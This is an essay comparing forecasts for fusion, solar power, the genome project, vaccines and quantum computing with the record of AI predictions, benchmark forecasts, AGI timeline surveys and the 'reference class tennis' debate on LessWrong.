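Fusion reactors would resemble fission plants much more than solar panels, but people who estimate their costs tend to assume that those costs will fall with experience as solar's have. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, collected 56 sources of cost and technical data on future fusion plants. For reactors that use magnetic confinement, such as tokamaks, the average estimated construction cost was $12,592 per kilowatt for the first plant and $6,086 for the tenth, in 2018 dollars. They calculate that this implies a learning rate of 19.5 per cent, about the same as solar's.

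Fission's historical learning rates ranged from 2 to 15 per cent, and were sometimes negative. At the positive rates, the tenth fusion plant would cost between about $7,300 and $11,800 per kilowatt. The gap comes from the cost studies' own figures and doesn't depend on Böhnlein and colleagues' preference for renewables over waiting for fusion.

The United States cancelled an experimental fusion reactor, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, after its costs rose sharply. Later reviews found that its planners had badly underestimated how hard the novel parts would be to make and check, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026).

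### Methods that already worked

When the genome project began in 1990, laboratories could already read DNA a few hundred letters at a time, but they needed to do it faster and more cheaply. Solar cells had generated electricity since 1954. By contrast, until 2022 no fusion experiment had released more energy than its lasers or heating systems delivered, and until 2021 nobody had repeatedly corrected both basic types of error in a qubit.

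The genome project also allows a good comparison between early and late results. Its laboratories finished 92 per cent of the genome ahead of schedule. With the same machines and money, they could not reliably read the long repeats in the remaining 8 per cent, which was not completed until 2022. Priorities also played a part in the delay, but the main obstacle was the lack of a method for reading those repeats.

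The vaccines are harder to classify. No regulator had previously approved an mRNA vaccine or a vaccine against any human coronavirus. In June 2020, the specialists in Kane and colleagues' study still saw a substantial chance that the first large trial would fail, so the problem did not look solved. However, the old killed-virus method also produced a vaccine that year. With hindsight, the virus was an easy target for several methods.

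A working method seems more like a requirement for arriving early than a cause of it, and is clearly not enough on its own. Fission had a working method, and so did the solar planners of 1975, who missed their cost target by 24 years.

### The HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that the government scientist Robert Gallo had found the virus that causes AIDS. She said a vaccine should be "ready for testing in approximately two years" (MIT Technology Review). *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government briefing paper issued the same day, gave the same estimate. Heckler had already made AIDS the government's "number-one health priority", according to her statement, which McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues.

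Heckler's promise was more modest than many people remember, because it was only about testing a vaccine. The timeline in Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* instead describes a hope that a vaccine "could be produced within two years". The first US trial began in 1987, about a year later than she promised, and there is still no vaccine. Heckler later recalled asking Gallo how long a vaccine would take and being told two years, according to an interview quoted on a National History Day website. She called the estimate "totally incorrect" and said nobody had known how difficult the virus's replication would make the problem.

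Lack of money is a poor explanation for the delay in developing an HIV vaccine. From the mid-2000s to the late 2010s, funders spent more than $800 million a year on HIV vaccine research. HIV differs from the virus that causes COVID-19 in ways that money couldn't change.

Most people recover from COVID-19, so vaccine designers knew that an immune response could defeat the virus and that they only had to provoke one in advance. Almost nobody's immune system clears HIV, because within days of infection the virus inserts its genes into the DNA of immune cells, where they remain for life. An HIV vaccine therefore has to block nearly every infection at the start, whereas a COVID-19 vaccine was useful if it stopped people falling ill.

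HIV is also a much harder vaccine target than the coronavirus was. In 2020 the coronavirus spike was almost the same everywhere, whereas HIV's surface protein varies enormously between strains and changes quickly even within one patient. A coat of sugars also shields most of the protein from antibodies. Antibodies against one strain therefore usually fail against others.

Some people infected with HIV eventually make antibodies that work against many strains, but usually only after years, when it is too late to help them. Researchers think that producing these antibodies in a healthy person requires a series of different shots that guide immune cells through many rare mutations. Messenger RNA lets them make each shot quickly, but they still have to work out what the shots should contain. For the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, they already knew to use the coronavirus's spike protein.

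As of 2026, no HIV vaccine has been licensed. The best result from a large trial is still from Thailand, where a vaccine was reported in 2009 to have reduced infections by about 31 per cent. A follow-up in South Africa stopped in 2020 because the vaccine wasn't working, and two large trials of a Johnson & Johnson vaccine failed in 2021 and 2023. Researchers went back to small trials, and in 2025 they reported that mRNA shots had started the desired immune changes in most volunteers, though some developed skin reactions. The same year, the US National Institutes of Health decided not to renew funding for the two university consortia behind much of this work.

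In June 2025, however, the FDA approved lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, for preventing HIV. In a trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it became infected. It isn't a vaccine, because it doesn't train the immune system and its protection fades. But if the milestone had been an injection that stops people catching HIV, it would have been reached 41 years after Heckler's announcement.

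Most of the other explanations don't account for the HIV vaccine's delay either. Doses would be small and easy to mass-produce, and Heckler's promise had a stated milestone, but researchers lacked a method that worked.

### Money and competition

Funding fits both fusion's delay and the early arrival of COVID-19 vaccines well. US fusion spending fell far below every plan that had a target date, while governments paid for the vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Solar also fits, as Schmidt pointed out to Roberts that panels were once the most expensive way to make electricity and that German and Spanish subsidies helped the industry grow beyond a niche market.

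The genome project is an exception to this pattern. It finished early even though it was underfunded in its first years and cost about what its planners had asked for, or slightly less. The HIV vaccine is also an exception, because it has not arrived despite heavy funding.

Success can also attract funding. Congress cut fusion's budget partly because the expected arrival dates kept getting later, so low funding was both a result and a cause of slow progress. A fairer test of fusion would be to fund it properly now. China spends an estimated $1.5 billion a year on it, almost double what the US government allocated in 2024, according to World Economic Forum (2026). That is still well short of the old plans. The 1976 programme that aimed for a reactor in 1998 called for about $3.6 billion (in 2024 dollars) for the year 1990.

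Competition does not clearly separate the early cases from the late ones, because it is present in both. Among the early cases, Celera challenged the public genome project, more than 200 vaccine candidates were in development by September 2020, and Chinese panel makers cut prices until most were losing money. Among the late ones, IBM, Google and Quantinuum compete to build quantum computers, and at least half a dozen fusion companies are racing to supply power to the grid. American reactor makers competed for decades while costs rose, whereas South Korea reported falling costs with a single builder.

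Competition may both speed up the work and lead companies to promise earlier dates. A fusion company that needs investors has a reason to name an earlier date than its rivals, as Helion did when it promised net electricity by 2024. If competition shortens the promised timeline by more than the actual one, the technology will look later relative to its forecast.

### Milestones and forecasters

A team with a fixed milestone can ignore everything that doesn't count towards it. The genome project's leaders defined a finished sequence in a way that left out the parts they couldn't read. In June 2020 the FDA said that a COVID-19 vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective, so companies knew what they had to show.

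Fusion had fixed milestones too. Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration reactor by 2000, and nobody built one. Solar had no agreed milestone after 2000 and still beat the projections. IBM met all its qubit-count targets without producing a commercially useful quantum computer, which shows the weakness of an easy milestone. Milestones seem to have less effect on how fast a technology develops than on whether people can agree that it arrived early.

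The forecasters' motives are a more plausible explanation, because they can account for one technology being both early and late. By early 2021 the United States had distributed far fewer vaccine doses than Operation Warp Speed had planned, but far more than the superforecasters had expected. The rollout was behind the officials' schedule and about a year ahead of the superforecasters' forecast. Solar was also late by some forecasts and early by others, over a longer period. Features of the vaccines or panels can't explain these differences, since the technology was the same in both comparisons.

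Only some forecasters had a clear reason to be cautious. Energy experts risked ridicule for predicting steep falls in cost, and some health officials were trying to manage expectations in 2020. But the superforecasters had no obvious reason for caution, and Greenpeace, which wanted solar to succeed, also projected too little of it. The clearest counterexample is the genome project, whose leaders had a strong incentive to overpromise because they were asking Congress for $3 billion, but still finished early.

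### Six explanations and five cases

In the table, solar means solar since 2000.

| Explanation | Genome | Solar | COVID-19 vaccines | Fusion | Quantum computing | Strongest exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, repeated units | yes | yes | yes, for doses | no | yes, for qubits | HIV vaccine |
| A method that already worked | yes, except for repeats | yes | partly | no | no | fission |
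| Funding above plan | no | yes | yes | no | no clear plan | HIV vaccine |
| Competition | yes, from 1998 | yes | yes | yes, recently | yes | US fission |
| Milestone fixed in advance | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, for qubits | fusion |
| Forecasters with reasons for caution | no | yes | some | no | no | genome |

Five cases are too few to tell which of the six features explains early arrival. Six features that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and these cases cover at most five of them. The features also tend to occur together, because a method that works attracts money and small units let more companies compete. Even a much longer list of cases might therefore not show which feature was responsible.

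A feature could also separate the early cases from the late ones by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each of the five cases had a feature, the result would match the pattern of three early and two late about once in 32 tries, so anyone who looks through a few dozen features will probably find one that fits perfectly. The pattern itself is doubtful, because quantum computing is counted as late although its best-known target dates are still in the future.

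Most of these features were also chosen after the outcomes were known. Malhotra and Schmidt's grid and Wilson and colleagues' study of unit size both appeared in 2020, when it was already clear that solar had become cheap and nuclear had not. Their wider samples make the findings more credible than those from five famous cases, but they cover only energy. The features still need testing on technologies whose outcomes are not yet known.

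Small modular reactors could provide such a test. Their makers plan to build fission plants from smaller, standardised units made in factories. Schmidt told Roberts that this would ideally move nuclear power from the worst corner of the grid towards the middle. The fuel, the physics and the regulators would stay much the same, so if costs fell quickly as the number of units grew, that would be good evidence that size and repetition matter. Böhnlein and colleagues note that there is so far no empirical evidence for the expected savings.

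## AI's own record of early and late forecasts

AI's record of missed predictions is about as long as fusion's, but since 2021 AI has also produced results years sooner than forecasters expected. Most of the missed predictions came from researchers and company leaders who said machines would soon take over some kind of work. The early results were mostly scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for testing AI models, and most of the people they surprised were outside forecasters.

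### Promises since 1955

In August 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for money to bring ten researchers to Dartmouth College for two months. Their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they predicted "a significant advance" on at least one such problem if a well-chosen group worked on it for a summer. The 1956 workshop launched the field but produced no such advance. The most impressive work shown there was a program that proved theorems in logic, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had started before the workshop. The proposal was a plan written to win a grant, and McCarthy and his colleagues underestimated the work much as Kahneman's curriculum team did.

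In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This prediction had a deadline, 1985, unlike his earlier remark about a "visible future", and it was wrong. He and Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline.

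Driverless cars are harder to score because the predictions were about different milestones. In 2016 Lyft's president said that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. Cars that drive themselves in some cities therefore arrived about when people predicted, but cars that can do so everywhere are years late.

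The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) describes this as a prediction that AI would automate all radiology jobs by 2021, which is a stronger claim than Hinton made. His actual prediction also failed. US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, and the ten years ran out in late 2026. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. On that reading he was partly right, since software now matches specialists at some image-reading tasks, but radiologists also do much other work.

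### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, that is, by September 2025, and essentially all of it within twelve. Bouchard calls the prediction "dead wrong", and *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's website scoring well-known predictions, lists it as missed.

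Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, both verdicts are right, and nothing since suggests that AI writes 90 per cent of it. If he meant code at companies like his own, the prediction was between a few months and more than a year late. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). But in June Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code merged into its products in May. The second figure is better evidence because it comes from a count, and it may still be below 90 per cent, 14 months after the prediction. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude.

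Engineers also still decide what to build and check the results, so AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work. In January 2026 Amodei made the broader claim that the industry was six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, a period that ends in January 2027.

Errors of this size seem typical of company leaders. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups of forecasters on the previous 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. AI experts were too cautious, and superforecasters and the public were even more cautious. Todd has a stake in this result because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He also marked down his own forecasts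 for being too slow.

### Benchmark scores that came early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9 per cent of them. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022, but *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3 per cent. They had not expected a score above 50 per cent until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast.

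Google published the 50.3 per cent result on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the contest had ended a day earlier. But Steinhardt had also paid a second group, chosen for its good record, to forecast the score for 2026. That group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3 per cent, even four years later.

Results on the other three benchmarks were closer to the forecasts. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, reached 68 per cent, against a forecast of 57, and scores on recognising actions in videos rose somewhat faster than expected. Progress was slower than expected on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise images that have been altered to fool it.

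Steinhardt took the jump into account in his own forecasts for June 2023, which he published in July 2022, and they were close to the results. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was slightly below his central estimate and the MMLU result slightly above it. The contest's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

A larger tournament in 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and specialists, among other things, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The specialists' central forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025 and the specialists 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's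 *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four questions about AI benchmarks and contests, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about everything. The superforecasters' central forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. On the 38 questions of all kinds that have resolved, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Energy experts likewise did no better than simple trends at forecasting solar costs.

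Experts were still too cautious in late 2025. In November and December, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

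However, the test set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's article, so a score of 33 per cent means five solved. When the survey began, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Experts misjudged the date by five years and the score by about three problems.

A later survey of the panel, in April and May 2026, gives similar but firmer evidence. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. The research group METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

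The steepest recent rise was on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. These errors could have lowered the early score, but they are unlikely to explain a score as low as 5 per cent.

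The best-known survey of AI forecasters for 2025 took place before Tier 4 existed, so it has no forecast to compare with this rise. For the original FrontierMath problems, the median forecast for the end of the year was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent.

### The same forecasters on scores and sales

That survey, by AI Digest, is useful because the same 421 people answered questions about both benchmarks and AI's effects in the world. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

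| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
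| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Of the five benchmark results, two beat the forecast, two matched it closely and one fell short, so benchmark scores did not always come early. Revenue, the table's nearest measure of deployment, was nearly twice the forecast. Part of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure. But even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- or threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given $19.2 billion at most, which is still too low. Public concern fell short of its forecast, and it is the only result that fits the idea that effects in the world come late.

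AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its posts on X and its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were far more optimistic about AI than most people, but they still underestimated sales. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also notes.

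SWE-bench Verified shows how flaws in a benchmark can make progress look late. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. These roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would have scored about 84 per cent. The forecast of 88 per cent may have been nearly impossible to meet for a model that had not seen the answers.

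Elsewhere, the two halves of AI's record come from different people answering different questions. Superforecasters and specialists with nothing to sell made most of the benchmark forecasts, answering questions that organisers wrote in advance. Many of the failed predictions about jobs and cars came from people promoting a technology, and those predictions became famous because they were bold. The COVID-19 vaccines showed the same divide, missing the officials' targets but arriving before the superforecasters' dates. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the loudest predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true, and that was also the result that most surprised forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

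The State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is a less selective record. It makes predictions for the next 12 months and grades them itself a year later. Of the 57 in its table, 30 came true, 8 partly did and 19 did not. By its own account, most of its misses were about timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that semiconductor firms in Taiwan and South Korea would become part of the trade war between the US and China. It graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

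Some of the gap between benchmarks and deployment is probably real. Solving 80 per cent of a benchmark's problems can be an excellent result, but a taxi that completed only 80 per cent of its trips safely would be too dangerous to use. Benchmark problems are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench give quick, clear feedback, unlike research on a company's millions of lines of code. These differences would explain why driverless cars and radiology went slowly, but they don't explain revenue, and we can't tell from them how long a delay will last.

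### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how companies might automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. It falls between a scenario and a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to the lead author's median when they began writing, but that they added details they knew might be unlikely in order to be specific.

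AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had some success with a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, though he erred in both directions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, about three years earlier than he expected. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he had predicted mid-2024. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not happen.

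In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had a model scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was well behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. In August the group raised its overall estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent.

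By November the group no longer thought that reality was simply behind the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if those figures were right, acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The calculation rests on one measure at one company. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times the historical rate, and the group warned that it had written the post quickly and might have made errors.

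*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the group's members pushed their dates for AGI back during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November all the forecasters in the post expected a harder milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027. Changes in both directions suggest less bias than the International Energy Agency's repeated upward revisions for solar. They also show how much the forecasts shift with each new piece of evidence.

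The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. If governments or companies do, the date will go untested, as the 1998 date for a fusion reactor did.

### Whether anyone can score a forecast of general AI

Forecasters disagree by more than 20 years about when general AI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. The table gives their central dates.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date | What settles it |
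|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | nothing stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers | 2027 | the forecasters' judgement |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | a list of tests |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "general" AI | October 2032 | a harder list, including assembling a model car |
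| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every non-physical job | 2047 | a vote of the panel |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | the same | 2050 | a vote of the panel |

The last two dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance, so they make AGI seem nearer than the experts' full forecast does. On that assumption, experts gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2050 and a 75 per cent chance before 2065. Without it, their date for an even chance is therefore roughly 2057. The milestone is also demanding, since the AI must do at least 90 per cent of the tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A footnote to the article defines AGI differently, as outperforming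 the best humans at the vast majority of such tasks.

The median Metaculus forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* moved ten months later in 17 months, from October 2027 in February 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026. In between, it moved earlier, to April 2027, by August 2025 and returned to October 2027 by that October. The median for the harder question barely moved, from July 2032 in early 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. The expected wait for the first date still shrank from 32 months to 25, whereas fusion's expected wait grew between the 1950s and the 1980s. But 17 months is a short period, and the people answering may have changed.

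A later median doesn't mean a forecast was missed, because the date hasn't come. Meeting Metaculus's tests also wouldn't settle much about whether AGI had arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the harder list of tests is too strict, because it requires robotics, and also too lax, because an AI could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

A vote has other problems. For a different question, about the speed of AI progress by 2030, the institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions, then reported the average answer as the probability of that description. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that a share of votes is not a probability. If everyone were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid progress", the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero.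 The AGI question avoids this by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but the result still depends on the panel's opinion of AI as well as on what AI can do.

Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that "AGI 2027" has no definition, so the State of AI Report's prediction can't be scored as written. This is odd because the report otherwise grades itself strictly. It scored its ten previous predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and counts a prediction with several conditions as a hit only if all of them came true.

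When a forecast leaves a term undefined, other people can sometimes define it. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* restated this as a claim precise enough to be proved false, and gave it about a 6 per cent chance of being true. It should be possible to check the restated claim within months, although Anthropic could say it meant something else. The 2022 tournament's question will take until 2030 to settle. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent.

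## Fusion and solar as rival analogies in debates about AI timelines

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so people who argue about the date rely on the records of other technologies, such as fusion and solar power. Each side can pick the comparison that suits it and dismiss the other's. Writers on LessWrong have called this "reference class tennis" since about 2009.

### Reference class tennis

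In October 2005, a thread on a futurists' mailing list titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* discussed how to forecast an event that seems to have no precedent. One writer suggested collecting past predictions of events that supposedly resembled nothing before them and counting how many came true. Another replied that if the reference class isn't obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

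The LessWrong user taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, showed how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of reference class. Critics of climate science are almost certainly wrong if the field is classed with mainstream science in general, whose critics rarely turn out to be right, but they are far more likely to be right if it is classed with highly politicised science. taw thought the problem went away only when both sides agreed on the class in advance, as they can for public construction projects.

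Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, answered in the comments that a remarkable number of disputes ended in "a game of reference class tennis". This seems to be one of the first uses of the phrase. He preferred to examine the subject directly. Another user objected that this often takes too much effort. For example, a sixteen-year-old who wants to know how many protons a gold atom has must trust a textbook. The user taw thought that even a fairly bad reference class was far more reliable than the best inside view anyone could expect.

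In January 2010 taw applied the outside view to AI and grouped belief in a coming "Singularity" with every other belief that a new world is about to arrive. taw gave that group a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky responded with *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*.

He thought it was rude to cry "outside view," because the speaker is telling others to stop gathering arguments and implying that anyone who continues is showing off. His main objection was that the experiments on student essays and Christmas shopping don't show how to forecast when the past cases are as different as farming and the origin of life. The outside view worked in those experiments because the new case resembled the past cases about as closely as they resembled each other. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

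Those examples came from a dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had described history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From this he projected that in the next mode the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. He objected that whoever turned out to be right could then say that the event had resembled their class all along. He preferred to reason about causes, though he accepted that this gave only weak and vague predictions.

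Hanson thought it unfair to say that he had tried to end the conversation, because he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually hadn't tried to end it. Hanson also denied that outside and inside views are two separate methods. In his account, outside views use surface features that have often proved useful, while inside views use longer chains of inference from less tested concepts, such as "self-improving". He wanted to see how well people had done in the past when they relied on those concepts.

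Yudkowsky was right that the experiments are weak evidence about forecasts made 20 years ahead, but he had no evidence that causal reasoning does better at that range. taw had asked for such evidence in the earlier thread, and Hanson had agreed that someone should collect dated forecasts and score the methods. In the studies that have since done this, extending a technology's own numerical trend has mostly worked better than asking experts, and trend extension involves neither comparing technologies nor analysing causes.

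The phrase is still used, as in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which applies it to the argument that robots could multiply very quickly because fruit fly populations double in days. The paper then defends detailed engineering forecasts with favourable cases of its own. In one, the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket got to space. The paper acknowledges that it selected these cases to illustrate its point.

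### The argument from fusion

The author of *agi is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* compares two unnamed technologies and asks which will come first. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Physicists fully understand the laws that govern fusion, while nobody agrees on what determines whether an AI system will work.
2. Scientists agree that the existing blueprint for a fusion reactor will work, while most think that no existing AI design will lead to AGI, however large it gets.
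3. Governments have committed tens of billions of dollars to fusion, while the largest AI projects cost tens of millions and people call even that too expensive.
4. A technology that has better theory, an agreed design and more money will not arrive later than one that lacks all three.
5. So AGI is at least as far away as commercial fusion.

The author left the fourth premise unstated. Commenters attacked all four, and the third has held up least well. One commenter pointed out that ITER's construction cost should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips over a similar number of years, rather than with the price of training a single model. Sceptics now complain that AI gets too much money. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said in an October 2025 lecture that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70%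 to AGI*.

On the second premise, the same commenter denied any consensus that tokamaks would produce useful energy. The author replied that about 99 per cent of people who had studied fusion thought a tokamak could release more energy than it consumed. But the conclusion requires a commercial reactor, which is harder to achieve than a net energy gain.

The first premise is true of the physics, but another commenter noted that the physics lets engineers calculate how hard fusion is and rule out approaches that can't work. AGI has no similar theory, so its difficulty is unknown and not necessarily greater than that of fusion.

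The best objection to the fourth premise was the example of a railway that Hitler planned during the Second World War. It would have crossed Europe on rails three metres apart, about twice the standard width. It needed no dramatic new technology and had a dictator's backing, but nobody built it, whereas people have since landed on the Moon and put computers in their pockets. The example shows that understanding and money don't settle the order in which technologies arrive. It can't show that they don't matter, since it is only one case and the war is an obvious reason the railway failed.

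Another objection was that the author had chosen the wrong kind of fusion. Engineers have been able to set off fusion in bombs for about 70 years, and only controlled fusion is hard. AGI might be more like the bomb, in that it could keep itself going once built. The commenter who raised this objection also answered it, noting that stars have sustained fusion for billions of years, whereas nobody has observed general intelligence anywhere but on Earth.

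### Promises that recede

The LessWrong post is about how difficult the two technologies are. Most people who mention fusion make a simpler argument, that its promoters have always said it would arrive soon and AI's promoters sound the same. This argument requires no premises about physics, only a pattern of missed dates and a reason to think the two groups are alike.

Donovan (2025), a longtime supporter of fusion, writes in *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* that promoters of superintelligence offer the same assurance that utopia is one round of investment away. He complains that easy promises crowd out rational arguments about what the technology needs, often because promoters assert that the hardest problems can wait. He is warning about how promoters behave, not claiming that the technology is impossible.

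The 2025 World of Weird Things article *how do you build the everything machine?* applies the old joke about fusion being 20 years away to AGI, but argues that the comparison is too generous to AGI. Fusion happens in every star, and engineers know why they struggle to reproduce it. AGI has no accepted definition, so its builders resemble the hero of a Slavic folk tale who is sent to fetch "I don't know what".

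Few well-known people explicitly compare AI with fusion. Marcus, perhaps the best-known sceptic, said in a lecture that he had heard for a quarter of a century that the problems would be solved next year with a little more data, but he didn't mention fusion there. In the comments on *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), a reader makes the comparison, writing that AGI, like fusion, is and always will be 5 to 10 years away. Quantum computing seems to play a smaller part in these arguments, perhaps because it has fewer famous missed dates.

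*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that by describing AGI as both imminent and long-term, AGI's promoters can avoid being held to account soon while keeping investment directed at an "ever-receding technological horizon".

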